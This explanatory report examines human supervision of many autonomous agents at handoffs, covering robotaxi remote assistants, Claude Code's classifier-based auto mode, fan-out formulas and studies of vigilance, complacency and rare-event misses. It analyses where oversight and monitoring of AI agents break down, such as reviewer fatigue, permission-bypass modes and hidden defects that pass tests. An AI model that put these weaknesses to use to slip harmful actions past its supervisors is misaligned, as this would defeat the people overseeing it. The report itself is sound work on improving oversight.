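# Human oversight of many autonomous agents when people step in only at handoffs

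## What supervision by handoff is and how its quality is measured

In supervision by handoff, one person, the supervisor, is responsible for several agents that work alone for long stretches, and steps in only when an agent requests help or a separate check stops one. The agents may be vehicles, robots, or AI programs that use tools such as a command line or a web browser. A handoff is the moment when a decision, or control itself, passes from an agent to a human. In the takeover that follows, the human works out what is going on and then decides or steers. Escalation means sending a decision to a human, and every such arrangement has an escalation policy, a rule (written down or embedded in software) for which decisions go to a human, when, and in what order.

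Robotaxis are the most visible case of supervision by handoff. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. When the driving software needs information it cannot get itself, it sends a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the assistants only answer these questions and do not watch any car continuously, and that the software can use or reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The post, written by a former naval aviator, objects to the common comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration.

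At a handoff, the human usually makes a decision without taking direct control of the agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, examined seven autonomous-vehicle companies and found that remote staff generally give guidance, approvals or clarifications while the software keeps driving. Tesla told the office that its staff can also drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour.

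A software developer running several coding agents is in a similar position. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's coding agent now runs for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier, an automated check separate from the agent, reviews each action before it happens. Safe actions go ahead. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the developer to approve actions manually. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro leave research agents running overnight and find finished code changes to review in the morning.

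A remote assistant's main job is to answer requests from cars, whereas a developer supervises agents while trying to build something. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count this double role among the reasons why oversight of AI agents goes badly. Remote assistants also face tighter deadlines, because a car stopped in a junction blocks traffic, while a code change can usually wait a few hours.

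### Three kinds of supervision

A person can approve every action, watch and interrupt, or act only at handoffs.

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In principle, nothing happens without consent under this scheme. But after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also argues that agents are worth having because they work with some autonomy, so a user who must review every action loses much of the benefit.

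Under the second kind, the agent acts without asking permission while the person follows along, ready to stop it. Developers seem to move toward this approach with practice. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study in which experienced users let the agent run for extended periods without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often during complex tasks. New users already approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. But following along takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five cooperating AI agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone following the work would have had to read something the length of a research paper.

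So with many agents, only the third kind is left. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the change as a move from giving commands to allocating attention, because detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but not with hundreds. The supervisor then sees only what the escalation policy sends. If that is too little, oversight becomes what Passi and Singh call "nominal", because the person can pause the agents but can't tell when to do so.

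Real arrangements mix the three. A developer in auto mode can still watch and interrupt the agent, and Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers depend on).

### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Whoever takes over must first understand the situation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this understanding situation awareness. The usual definition, published by Mica Endsley in 1995, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

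Suppose a remote assistant opens a video feed from a stopped car. At the first level, she sees a fire engine, some cones and a man waving. At the second, she understands that the man is directing traffic into the opposite lane. At the third, she foresees that a bus approaching in that lane will arrive before the car can clear it. If she stops at the second level, she gives an answer that sounds sensible but sends the car into the path of the bus. The same levels apply to code. A developer can see that a command deletes a folder, and even know what the folder contains, without foreseeing that tonight's backup job will fail without it.

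"Out of the loop" is the common phrase for someone who lacks this understanding because automation has been doing the work. The phrase is at least as old as a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control, and for decades people used it loosely. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) reports the conclusions of a working group from Europe, North America and Japan whose members disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on two criteria, whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group treats these states as parts of a continuum. It also holds that monitoring requires the driver to understand how the situation will develop,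 as well as pay attention to it.

The definitions from driving distinguish the three kinds of supervision fairly well when applied to agents in general. A person who watches and interrupts is on the loop. A person who approves every action is on the loop if they read the requests and out of it if they click through them, though an observer might not be able to tell which they are doing. A person who acts only at handoffs starts each takeover out of the loop, because the job doesn't involve them until then.

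Merat and colleagues accept that a design can deliberately put a driver out of the loop, where the driver need only be ready to respond to a request. They doubt that this always works, and suggest that such a driver may in practice have to keep monitoring in order to be ready. They call for more studies of whether people can go safely from out of the loop to in control without a period of monitoring in between. They also insist on separating the state of being out of the loop from its consequences. A person who has not followed what the automation did is out of the loop. The usual fear is that this person will respond slowly or wrongly to a request, but how slowly and how wrongly should be measured.

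### The chance that a harmful action is stopped

"The presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight," as Mitchell and colleagues write. A useful measure therefore has to be able to come out low with a competent person at every desk. This one can:

*chance that a harmful action is stopped = chance that it is escalated × chance that a human answers in time × chance that the human decides rightly*

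The second chance is calculated only over escalated actions, and the third only over escalated actions that a human answered in time. With these definitions, the product is exact if the human is the only safeguard. If software can also stop an action, as when a classifier blocks a command and the agent abandons the action, those stops need to be counted separately.

The first factor depends on the agent and the checks around it. A confidently mistaken agent sends no request, so even the best supervisor will not learn of the action unless a separate check catches it.

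How soon a person must answer to be "in time" depends on whether the agent has a safe hold, a state in which it can wait for an answer without causing harm. Several robotaxi companies told Markey's office that a car which cannot reach its remote staff will often pull over. A command that has not yet run can almost always wait safely. When an agent works overnight, a morning review is soon enough for code that nobody has merged into the main program, but too late to stop the agent from deleting a file at 2 a.m.

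An incident with a school bus illustrates the third factor. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's software could reject advice, but that did not prevent the error. Other errors can be much harder to see. Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory where researchers had a coding agent compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the group. Its figure happened to fall within tolerance, so a reviewer who looked only at the result would have approved it.

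Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an escalation policy catches 90 percent of harmful actions, a human answers 95 percent of those in time, and the human decides correctly in 80 percent of the cases answered. The share of harmful actions stopped is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 100 never reach a human, 45 get an answer too late, 171 get a wrong answer, and 684 are stopped.

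Escalating everything can make oversight worse, because the supervisor grows tired from reading many requests, nearly all of them harmless. The first factor rises to 1, which would raise the product to 0.76 if nothing else changed. But if fatigue reduces the supervisor's accuracy to 0.5, the product is 0.48, well below its starting value.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Escalated | Answered in time | Decided rightly | Stopped |
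|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate selected actions | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Escalate everything, human unchanged | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Escalate everything, human tired | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

In this example, escalating everything is worthwhile only while accuracy stays above 0.72. Real accuracy may be far lower. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

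So the factors depend on one another, and not only through fatigue. More requests also mean a longer queue, which lowers the second factor (the table's fixed value of 0.95 is generous). A supervisor who takes more care over each request may decide better but leave the next agent waiting. People who tire of requests switch them off, which lowers the first factor again. By Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

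The 0.8 is the supervisor's accuracy on the cases that one particular policy hands off. If a policy hands off different cases, perhaps subtler ones, the supervisor's accuracy will differ, even if they are well rested. So nobody can measure the three factors once, in separate studies, and multiply them for a new design.

The product also gives all harms the same weight. Anthropic had an AI model grade real sessions for harm on a scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An escalation policy that misses one action in ten is tolerable if the missed actions only overwrite scratch files.

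### The costs on the other side

The measure must also account for needless interruptions, delay, and refusals of safe actions, because a supervisor who refused every request would decide correctly about every harmful action but would be useless. Foster describes an escalation policy as a balance between the burden of interruption and the risk of letting the agent proceed alone.

If the agents in the invented example take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, the selective policy escalates 9 of the 10 and, say, 50 harmless ones. At half a minute each, reviewing these takes the supervisor about 30 minutes a day. Escalating everything takes more than eight hours, and 990 of the 1,000 interruptions are needless. If the supervisor wrongly refuses 2 percent of safe requests, the selective policy blocks one good action a day and escalating everything blocks about twenty. The agents also have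 to wait for each decision. Escalating everything is worse on every count here, since it also stops fewer of the harmful actions, but the choice is rarely so easy. More often, a designer has to decide how many needless interruptions are worth accepting to prevent one accident, and that number is higher for a school bus than for a scratch file.

Figures that appear to measure the quality of oversight often combine harmful and safe actions. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests, but this doesn't show that they reviewed carelessly, because most requests were probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would have approved most of them too. At the payroll company Gusto, the classifier denied at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the check is effective without slowing legitimate tasks, but a count of denials cannot show that,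 because it does not separate harmful actions from safe ones.

The public has even less information about robotaxis. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't work out how much interruption any fleet generates. Even that figure wouldn't reveal the first factor, because a harmful action that never reached a human leaves no request to count.

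## How many agents one person can supervise

Longer queues and tired supervisors limit how large a fleet can be. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise before performance falls below an acceptable level. Estimates usually start from neglect time, which is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to bring it back up to standard.

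### The fan-out formula

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the formula with a timeline. A supervisor helps one agent and then leaves it alone. While it works, she can help others, one after another, until the first needs her again. The number of others that fit into the gap is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first agent back gives:

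*FO = NT/IT + 1*

where FO is fan-out, NT neglect time and IT interaction time. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, ten others fit into the gap and the fan-out is 11. The supervisor never gets a break, because eleven agents at 2 minutes each fill the 22-minute cycle exactly.

Neglect time is shorter when the standard for acceptable performance is stricter. A looser standard lengthens it, but Crandall and colleagues point out that an agent left alone for longer may also take longer to put right. So a fan-out of 11 is hard to interpret without knowing the level of performance that goes with it.

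The researchers measured the two durations by having 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. After attending to one robot, each student had to leave it alone for a set time while guiding a second robot or doing two-digit sums. The researchers recorded how far the first robot's performance fell during that time and how quickly it recovered afterwards. Robots following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds alone. Robots that had only a joystick command, or an instruction for the next intersection, were at or near zero by then.

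The waypoint robots lost part of their advantage when eight people repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building. The real robot's position estimate was inaccurate, so waypoints placed on the map did not always match the intended spots in the building. Simulators can therefore overestimate neglect times.

### Adding the waits

The simple formula describes an ideal case. According to *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007), it holds only if requests come one at a time and get immediate help, and the person is never idle while a vehicle needs attention and always turns to the right vehicle.

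Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time (WT) to the formula. Part of it is time in the queue, while the person is busy with another vehicle. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, when a vehicle needs help and the person hasn't noticed. The time she takes to reorient herself after turning to a new vehicle already counts as interaction time. The corrected formula is:

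*FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1*

If each handoff in the example involves 3 minutes of waiting, fan-out drops from 11 to 20/(2 + 3) + 1 = 5.

This correction is harsh, since with five agents the supervisor gives 10 minutes of help in every 25-minute cycle and is busy only 40 percent of the time. The waiting takes up the agents' time, not hers. Cummings and Mitchell still include it in the denominator because a vehicle performs below standard while it waits, and they present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. Including it makes sense for a drone over hostile territory, but a coding agent with a safe hold loses only time, so the corrected formula is probably too pessimistic for such agents.

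Waits also depend on the size of the fleet, which makes the formula easy to misuse. Suppose that requests arrive at random, and that the time an agent works alone and the time it needs help both vary widely, following exponential distributions with averages of 20 and 2 minutes. A standard model from queueing theory, originally for a mechanic looking after several machines, then gives the following figures.

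| Agents in the fleet | Share of time supervisor is busy | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out by the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.9 min | 7.8 |
| 6 | 52% | 1.3 min | 7.1 |
| 7 | 59% | 1.7 min | 6.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 min | 5.8 |
| 9 | 73% | 2.8 min | 5.2 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 min | 4.2 |

The formula's limit depends on the size of the fleet in which the wait is measured. The 3-minute wait in a fleet of nine or ten gives a limit of five agents, while the wait of under a minute in a fleet of five gives a limit of nearly eight. Fleet size and the calculated limit are equal between six and seven, so six is the largest fleet that does not exceed the limit calculated from its own wait. A cruder rule, keeping the supervisor busy less than 70 percent of the time, gives a similar limit of eight. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when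 they were busier than that. These figures are averages for a steady flow of requests, and a sudden surge makes the waits much longer.

### What happened when people tried it

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves and attacked air defences, in two half-hour sessions with seven or thirteen events that called for a new plan. The drones waited mostly because participants had not noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Including the waits reduced predicted capacity by 36 percent even with the most automated software, which let the drones arm and fire unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds, and by up to 67 percent with other versions.

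One of the aids highlighted busy periods in the coming schedule and suggested changes, but participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble.

The experiment is weaker evidence about fleet size than its percentages suggest. Only three people used each version of the software. Every participant had four drones, so the lower capacities come from the formula, not from observation. Under supervision by handoff, much of the delay before someone notices a problem should also disappear, because the agent asks for help. The delay remains when an agent doesn't detect that it needs help, such as when a drone's navigation system slowly drifts, and a log of requests would not show this delay.

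In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people each supervised fleets of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it "blew up", destroying everything still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. At each pickup, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for the kind of judgment a robot might need from a person. A warning appeared on the screen when a robot needed something, so the set-up resembles supervision by handoff.

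Participants collected more objects as the fleet grew to six robots, but not as it grew further. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Results were best with four to six robots. As the fleet grew, interaction time hardly changed, but participants became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried predicted fan-out correctly every time. The simple formula predicted a higher fan-out when the measurements came from people supervising more robots. People with two robots fiddled with routes that looked odd, which shortened the time the robots spent alone, called neglect time. People with eight robots had no time for this, and the measured neglect time rose steeply. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the supervisor's habits, and a company that measures it in a small pilot may get a number that doesn't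 hold for a larger fleet. The formula with waits was more consistent, but its predictions were too low.

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a larger study with the same maze and 64 participants, in which the best fleet size was again four to six vehicles. Participants were poor judges of their own fan-out. Those with eight vehicles could have avoided any disadvantage by leaving two parked outside, and some did, but the average participant with eight sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. In the last minute, participants rushed to reroute vehicles out of the maze, often too late.

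The number of vehicles one person can supervise varies much more across studies, mostly because the vehicles were automated to different degrees. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments in which one person handled between one and twelve vehicles. A person who had to navigate a drone and also manage its sensors handled only one. People managed four or five when software proposed actions for them to approve. They managed eight to twelve only when navigation was automated and they had at most a veto. The twelve were cruise missiles, which fly fast and one way, leaving the operator little to decide.

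These maximums call for caution because all of them came from simulators, and in most of the studies an expert observer simply judged whether performance was acceptable. When the researchers built a model that penalized missed targets and delays, the best number was two to four, and performance fell markedly beyond about five.

More automation also changes how the person makes each decision. In one of the reviewed experiments, people supervising four to eight combat drones had grown so used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals that they approved more attacks on non-targets. Judged only by the number of drones, this would have looked like a success. A measure of fan-out therefore has to include the quality of the decisions, because a supervisor can otherwise raise it by agreeing faster.

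### Working below full load, and sharing a fleet

The formula treats every spare minute as room for another agent. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, examines whether a supervisor might do better to leave some of that time free. In its computer simulation, a robot's performance rises while a person attends to it and falls afterwards. A fully loaded supervisor returns to each robot just as its performance reaches the minimum acceptable level, but one with spare time can return earlier and raise it higher. Total output was greatest when the supervisor left half of her capacity free, so if she could supervise at most ten robots, she got more from five.

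The figure of one half depends on the model, as Whetten and colleagues acknowledge, and the simulation leaves out human errors and any loss from switching between agents. The general idea is plausible for agents that do better work with more attention. It is less plausible for a robotaxi that needs one answer and then drives on, because a second answer adds nothing. A person's workload can also be too low, since someone with very little to do may stop paying attention.

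The same researchers also ran an experiment with 48 people, of whom 16 worked alone and 32 in pairs. They used six robots to search buildings for bombs, or fourteen to search for bombs and mines. Members of a pair saw the same map and could chat, and either could command any robot. If their commands conflicted, the robot followed the latest one.

A second person made the work easier but added little output. With six robots, pairs found 7.1 bombs on average and people working alone found 5. With fourteen, pairs cleared 30.5 mines and individuals 28. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain to the task, since there were only five buildings to search and participants cleared the easy mines first. In the harder condition, paired participants answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 percent less time pressure. This suggests the pairs had spare capacity,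 but the experiment gave them little to use it for and doesn't show that spare capacity improves the main task.

Dividing the work by type seemed to help. The more unequally two partners split the mine-sweeping robots, the more mines the pair cleared, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure comes from only eight pairs, and good pairs may have been quicker to think of dividing the work this way. In the simulation, two people with five robots each did better than one person with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for communication between them. This result supports hiring more supervisors.

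### What robotaxi staffing ratios show

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. That is more than three times the largest fleet in the drone experiments, but it isn't a fan-out in the same sense because no assistant is assigned 43 particular cars. Much as in a call centre, each request goes to whichever qualified assistant is free.

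An assistant's workload depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about 340 miles and 34 rides per assistant per hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, and an assistant should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, she can handle 84 requests an hour. The staff could then support a fleet that asked for help every four miles, or two to three times a ride. If each request takes ten minutes, she can handle four an hour, and the same staff could support only one request every 80 miles or so. The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant is consistent with both cases, and also with a fleet that hardly ever asks for help and leaves its assistants idle much of the time. The ratio also doesn't show how many of the 3,000 cars are on the road at a given moment.

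All seven companies withheld the missing number, the request rate, from Senator Markey's inquiry. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote for the self-driving truck company Aurora that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that such numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. The concern about comparison is fair, since one company may count a passenger-seat check as a request and another may not, but a common definition would resolve it.

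In its reply, Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial because the car resolves the vast majority before an assistant answers. An outsider would therefore need both the number of requests sent and the number that people answered. Waymo also wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it tracks them by city and time of day to plan staffing, but it withheld these figures and its staffing ratios as trade secrets. Motional came closest to disclosing such figures. It wrote that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026, but the total number of interactions is unknown and could have risen or fallen.

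Zoox described the most useful practice, which is to monitor in real time how busy its remote assistants are. When they have too much to do, it can call in more staff, pass work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders. That last step keeps the fleet within what the assistants can handle, which is how fan-out ought to work. Zoox did not say how heavy the workload must be before it takes these steps.

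The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey was also concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. For signals from the car, it lists average one-way latencies ranging from 100–140 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's delay was 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice.

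These delays hardly affect how many cars an assistant can handle. A Waymo request takes seconds to answer, and the assistant presumably spends most of that time looking and thinking, so an extra tenth of a second each way adds little. The danger is that the assistant is judging a slightly old picture. All seven companies rely on the car to reject advice that no longer fits the situation, but that safeguard failed in the school-bus case.

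Qualifications have a larger effect on staffing. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this a safety risk and found no similar policy elsewhere, although Motional exempts a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting a licence. The office doesn't know whether the assistant in the school-bus case had an American licence. Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request, and only a team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. The 70 people on duty are therefore divided into several smaller pools. After a bad accident, a queue can form for the American team while assistants qualified for simpler questions are idle.

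### Whether fan-out applies to AI agents

People are running more AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that weekly active use of Codex, OpenAI's platform for coding and other office work, rose sharply in the first six months of 2026. OpenAI's own staff have no cap on their AI use, so attention is more likely to limit them than cost. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and research staff in August 2025, interviewed 53 people in depth, and found that AI was radically changing the nature of developers' work. But neither finding shows that fan-out has risen. A thousand new users with one agent each run as many agents as a hundred with ten each, but only the second group has the kind of supervision problem the formula describes. Even a count of the agents a developer runs at once would not show how many the developer was really supervising.

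The same arithmetic applies whether an agent flies or writes code, because it uses the share of a person's time that the agent needs. A developer who keeps half the day for her own work has half the time for agents, so the fan-out of 11 in the first example falls to five.

The number of agents one person can supervise is harder to estimate when their tasks differ. Codex users also have agents draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication, so one person's agents may have little in common. For mixed fleets, Crandall and colleagues propose checking whether each agent can be left alone long enough for the person to help all the others. Suppose a developer has one agent writing tests (30 minutes alone, then 2 minutes of help), one reorganising old code (20 and 5) and one investigating a fault in a live service (5 and 4). Together they take up 71 percent of her time, but helping the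 first two takes 7 minutes and the third can be left for only 5. If the first two need help at the same time and she deals with both, the investigation goes wrong or stalls. This example also leaves out the effort of switching between tasks, which Nehme and Cummings expect to vary with the combination of tasks, since the person has to replace one mental picture with another.

Coding agents also break the assumption that agents are independent. Two of them may edit the same file, or one may build on the other's mistake. Crandall and colleagues saw a mild form of this dependence when 24 people supervised three robots that could each collect any of the goals. Predictions from single-robot measurements were mostly close. In complicated mazes with the less autonomous robots, however, people finished sooner than predicted, because they posted robots in different areas and ignored any whose area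 was quiet. Dependence helped in that case, but between coding agents it could just as easily add work.

Neglect time is the hardest part to transfer. In the maze, the researchers could compute at every moment how fast a robot was approaching its goal, and so see when its performance dropped. Nobody has such a measure for a coding agent halfway through a task. A developer can easily measure how long the agent runs before it stops or asks a question, but this can be very different from its neglect time. If an agent works for two hours and then needs ten minutes of review, the formula gives 120/10 + 1 = 13 agents. But if the agent misread the task after 20 minutes and spent the rest of the time building on the error, its neglect time was 20 minutes and the fan-out is 20/10 + 1 = 3. In the fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh observed, even the finished result looked acceptable, so a developer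 could have kept overestimating the neglect time indefinitely.

Interaction time may also grow with neglect time, because an agent that works longer leaves more to read. If each hour of work needs ten minutes of review, fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7 for one-hour runs and 120/20 + 1 = 7 for two-hour runs. Longer runs then mean fewer interruptions but no more agents per person. Fan-out rises only if each hour of work needs less review, either because the work is better or because another check replaces part of the reading, though it also appears to rise if the developer starts to skim.

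For now, the formula is more useful to developers for ruling out fleets that are plainly too large than for finding the right size. To find the right size, an employer could copy the maze experiments by giving the same developers two, four, six and eight agents on comparable work and scoring what they finish, including any faults found weeks later. Asking developers how many agents they can handle would be easier, but their answers may be unreliable, since the maze participants who sent in too many robots presumably thought they could handle them.

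## What happens to a supervisor's attention between handoffs

A supervisor can miss an important request even when the number of agents is manageable. Psychologists have studied four causes, which are easy to confuse because each can lead to a missed danger. Attention declines over a long watch, people stop checking automation that has been working well, they overlook things that rarely appear, and they lose skills they no longer use.

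### The decline of vigilance over a watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could keep watch effectively. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step every second, and report the rare occasions when it skipped a step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more gradually for the rest of the two-hour session.

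Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement and still disagree about its cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe how researchers in the early 1960s began to interpret it with signal detection theory, in which the watcher may get worse at telling targets from everything else or may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another review from 2025, cites researchers who think much of the decline is a growing reluctance to respond, caused by falling motivation and effort. If they are right, a watcher who misses a target late in a shift may still be able to see it.

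Researchers also disagree about whether vigilance declines only in laboratory experiments. Wohleber et al. (2019) contrast two views. Hancock blames experimental displays that bore people and take away their sense of control, while Warm expects a decline wherever automation turns an active operator into a monitor. Both views predict much the same for drone crews, because their actual job is also dull. Predator drone operators work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting, according to MIT News.

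In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles mostly organised themselves and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task over time, and they were distracted for almost half of the session. Yet their reactions to events generated by the system generally became faster. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the time, but returned to the task at regular intervals.

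That is fairly good news for supervision by handoff, where an alert calls the person back, but less reassuring for problems that trigger no alert. A developer who reads permission requests is also keeping a kind of watch, because they are alerted to each request but have to notice for themselves whether it is dangerous.

### Complacency toward reliable automation

In this research, complacency means failing to check automation because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. The software missed some, and the participants had ten seconds to notice those themselves.

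For one group the software was equally reliable throughout, correcting 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some people and 9 for the rest. For the other group it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. People with the changeable software soon became good at catching the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they detected more than 80 percent of them. The detection rate of people with the consistent software stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but still did worse than the other.

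Within the consistent group, it made no difference whether the software missed two faults per block or seven, so the number of missed faults can't explain the result, at least within that range. Software that behaved the same way for a long time seems to have made people complacent, even when it was plainly mediocre. The researchers suspected that software that is 99 percent reliable or better would also make people complacent, but they tested nothing above 87.5 percent.

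*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. The gap in failure detection between consistent and changeable software opened after about 20 minutes, but only when people had other work to do. When they only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind. A remote assistant who only answers requests from cars is therefore better placed to notice failures than a developer who is writing something else while the agents run.

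An experiment with a coding agent suggests that complacency can return very quickly after a visible failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed its tests in two, and passed its tests despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between.

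Only six people contributed to the figure of 1 in 11, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Across the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after they encountered a visible failure (39 and 40 percent). One person the team had interviewed beforehand described the habit: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

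### Missing things because they are rare

People also miss rare targets when they are fresh and have no automation to trust. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

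Signal detection theory shows why this can happen to someone who is trying to be accurate. Suppose that every request gives the supervisor some impression of danger, which varies from one request to the next. The impressions from safe requests average 0, those from dangerous requests average *d*, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The supervisor refuses any request whose impression exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off with the lowest total cost of errors is:

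*cut-off = d/2 + ln(R/C)/d*

where R is the number of safe requests for each dangerous one, and C is how many times worse it is to miss a danger than to refuse something safe. With *d* set at 2, which describes a reasonably perceptive supervisor, the formula gives these results.

| Dangerous requests (invented numbers) | Cost of a miss (C) | Cut-off | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused |
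|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 2.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The supervisor is equally perceptive in all four rows. In the second row she lets 90 percent of the dangers through because dangerous requests are so rare that most refusals based on moderate suspicion would be mistakes. With a larger penalty for misses, she again catches 84 percent, but she also refuses about one safe request in six. People don't explicitly do this calculation, but they do seem to become more reluctant to respond when targets are rare. The model also predicts that reviewers with little to lose, like those in many oversight experiments, will catch few dangers.

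### The loss of skill through disuse

A supervisor who notices a problem still needs the skill to deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from process plants and flight decks to argue that automation takes this skill away while making it more necessary. Designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. One of these is taking over when something goes wrong, which may require unusual actions. The person therefore needs more skill than average, but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

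Bainbridge described how operators can lose, or never develop, manual skill, knowledge of the plant, and a sense of its current state. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves is harder to recall the less often someone uses it, and it develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need a sense of what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without it.

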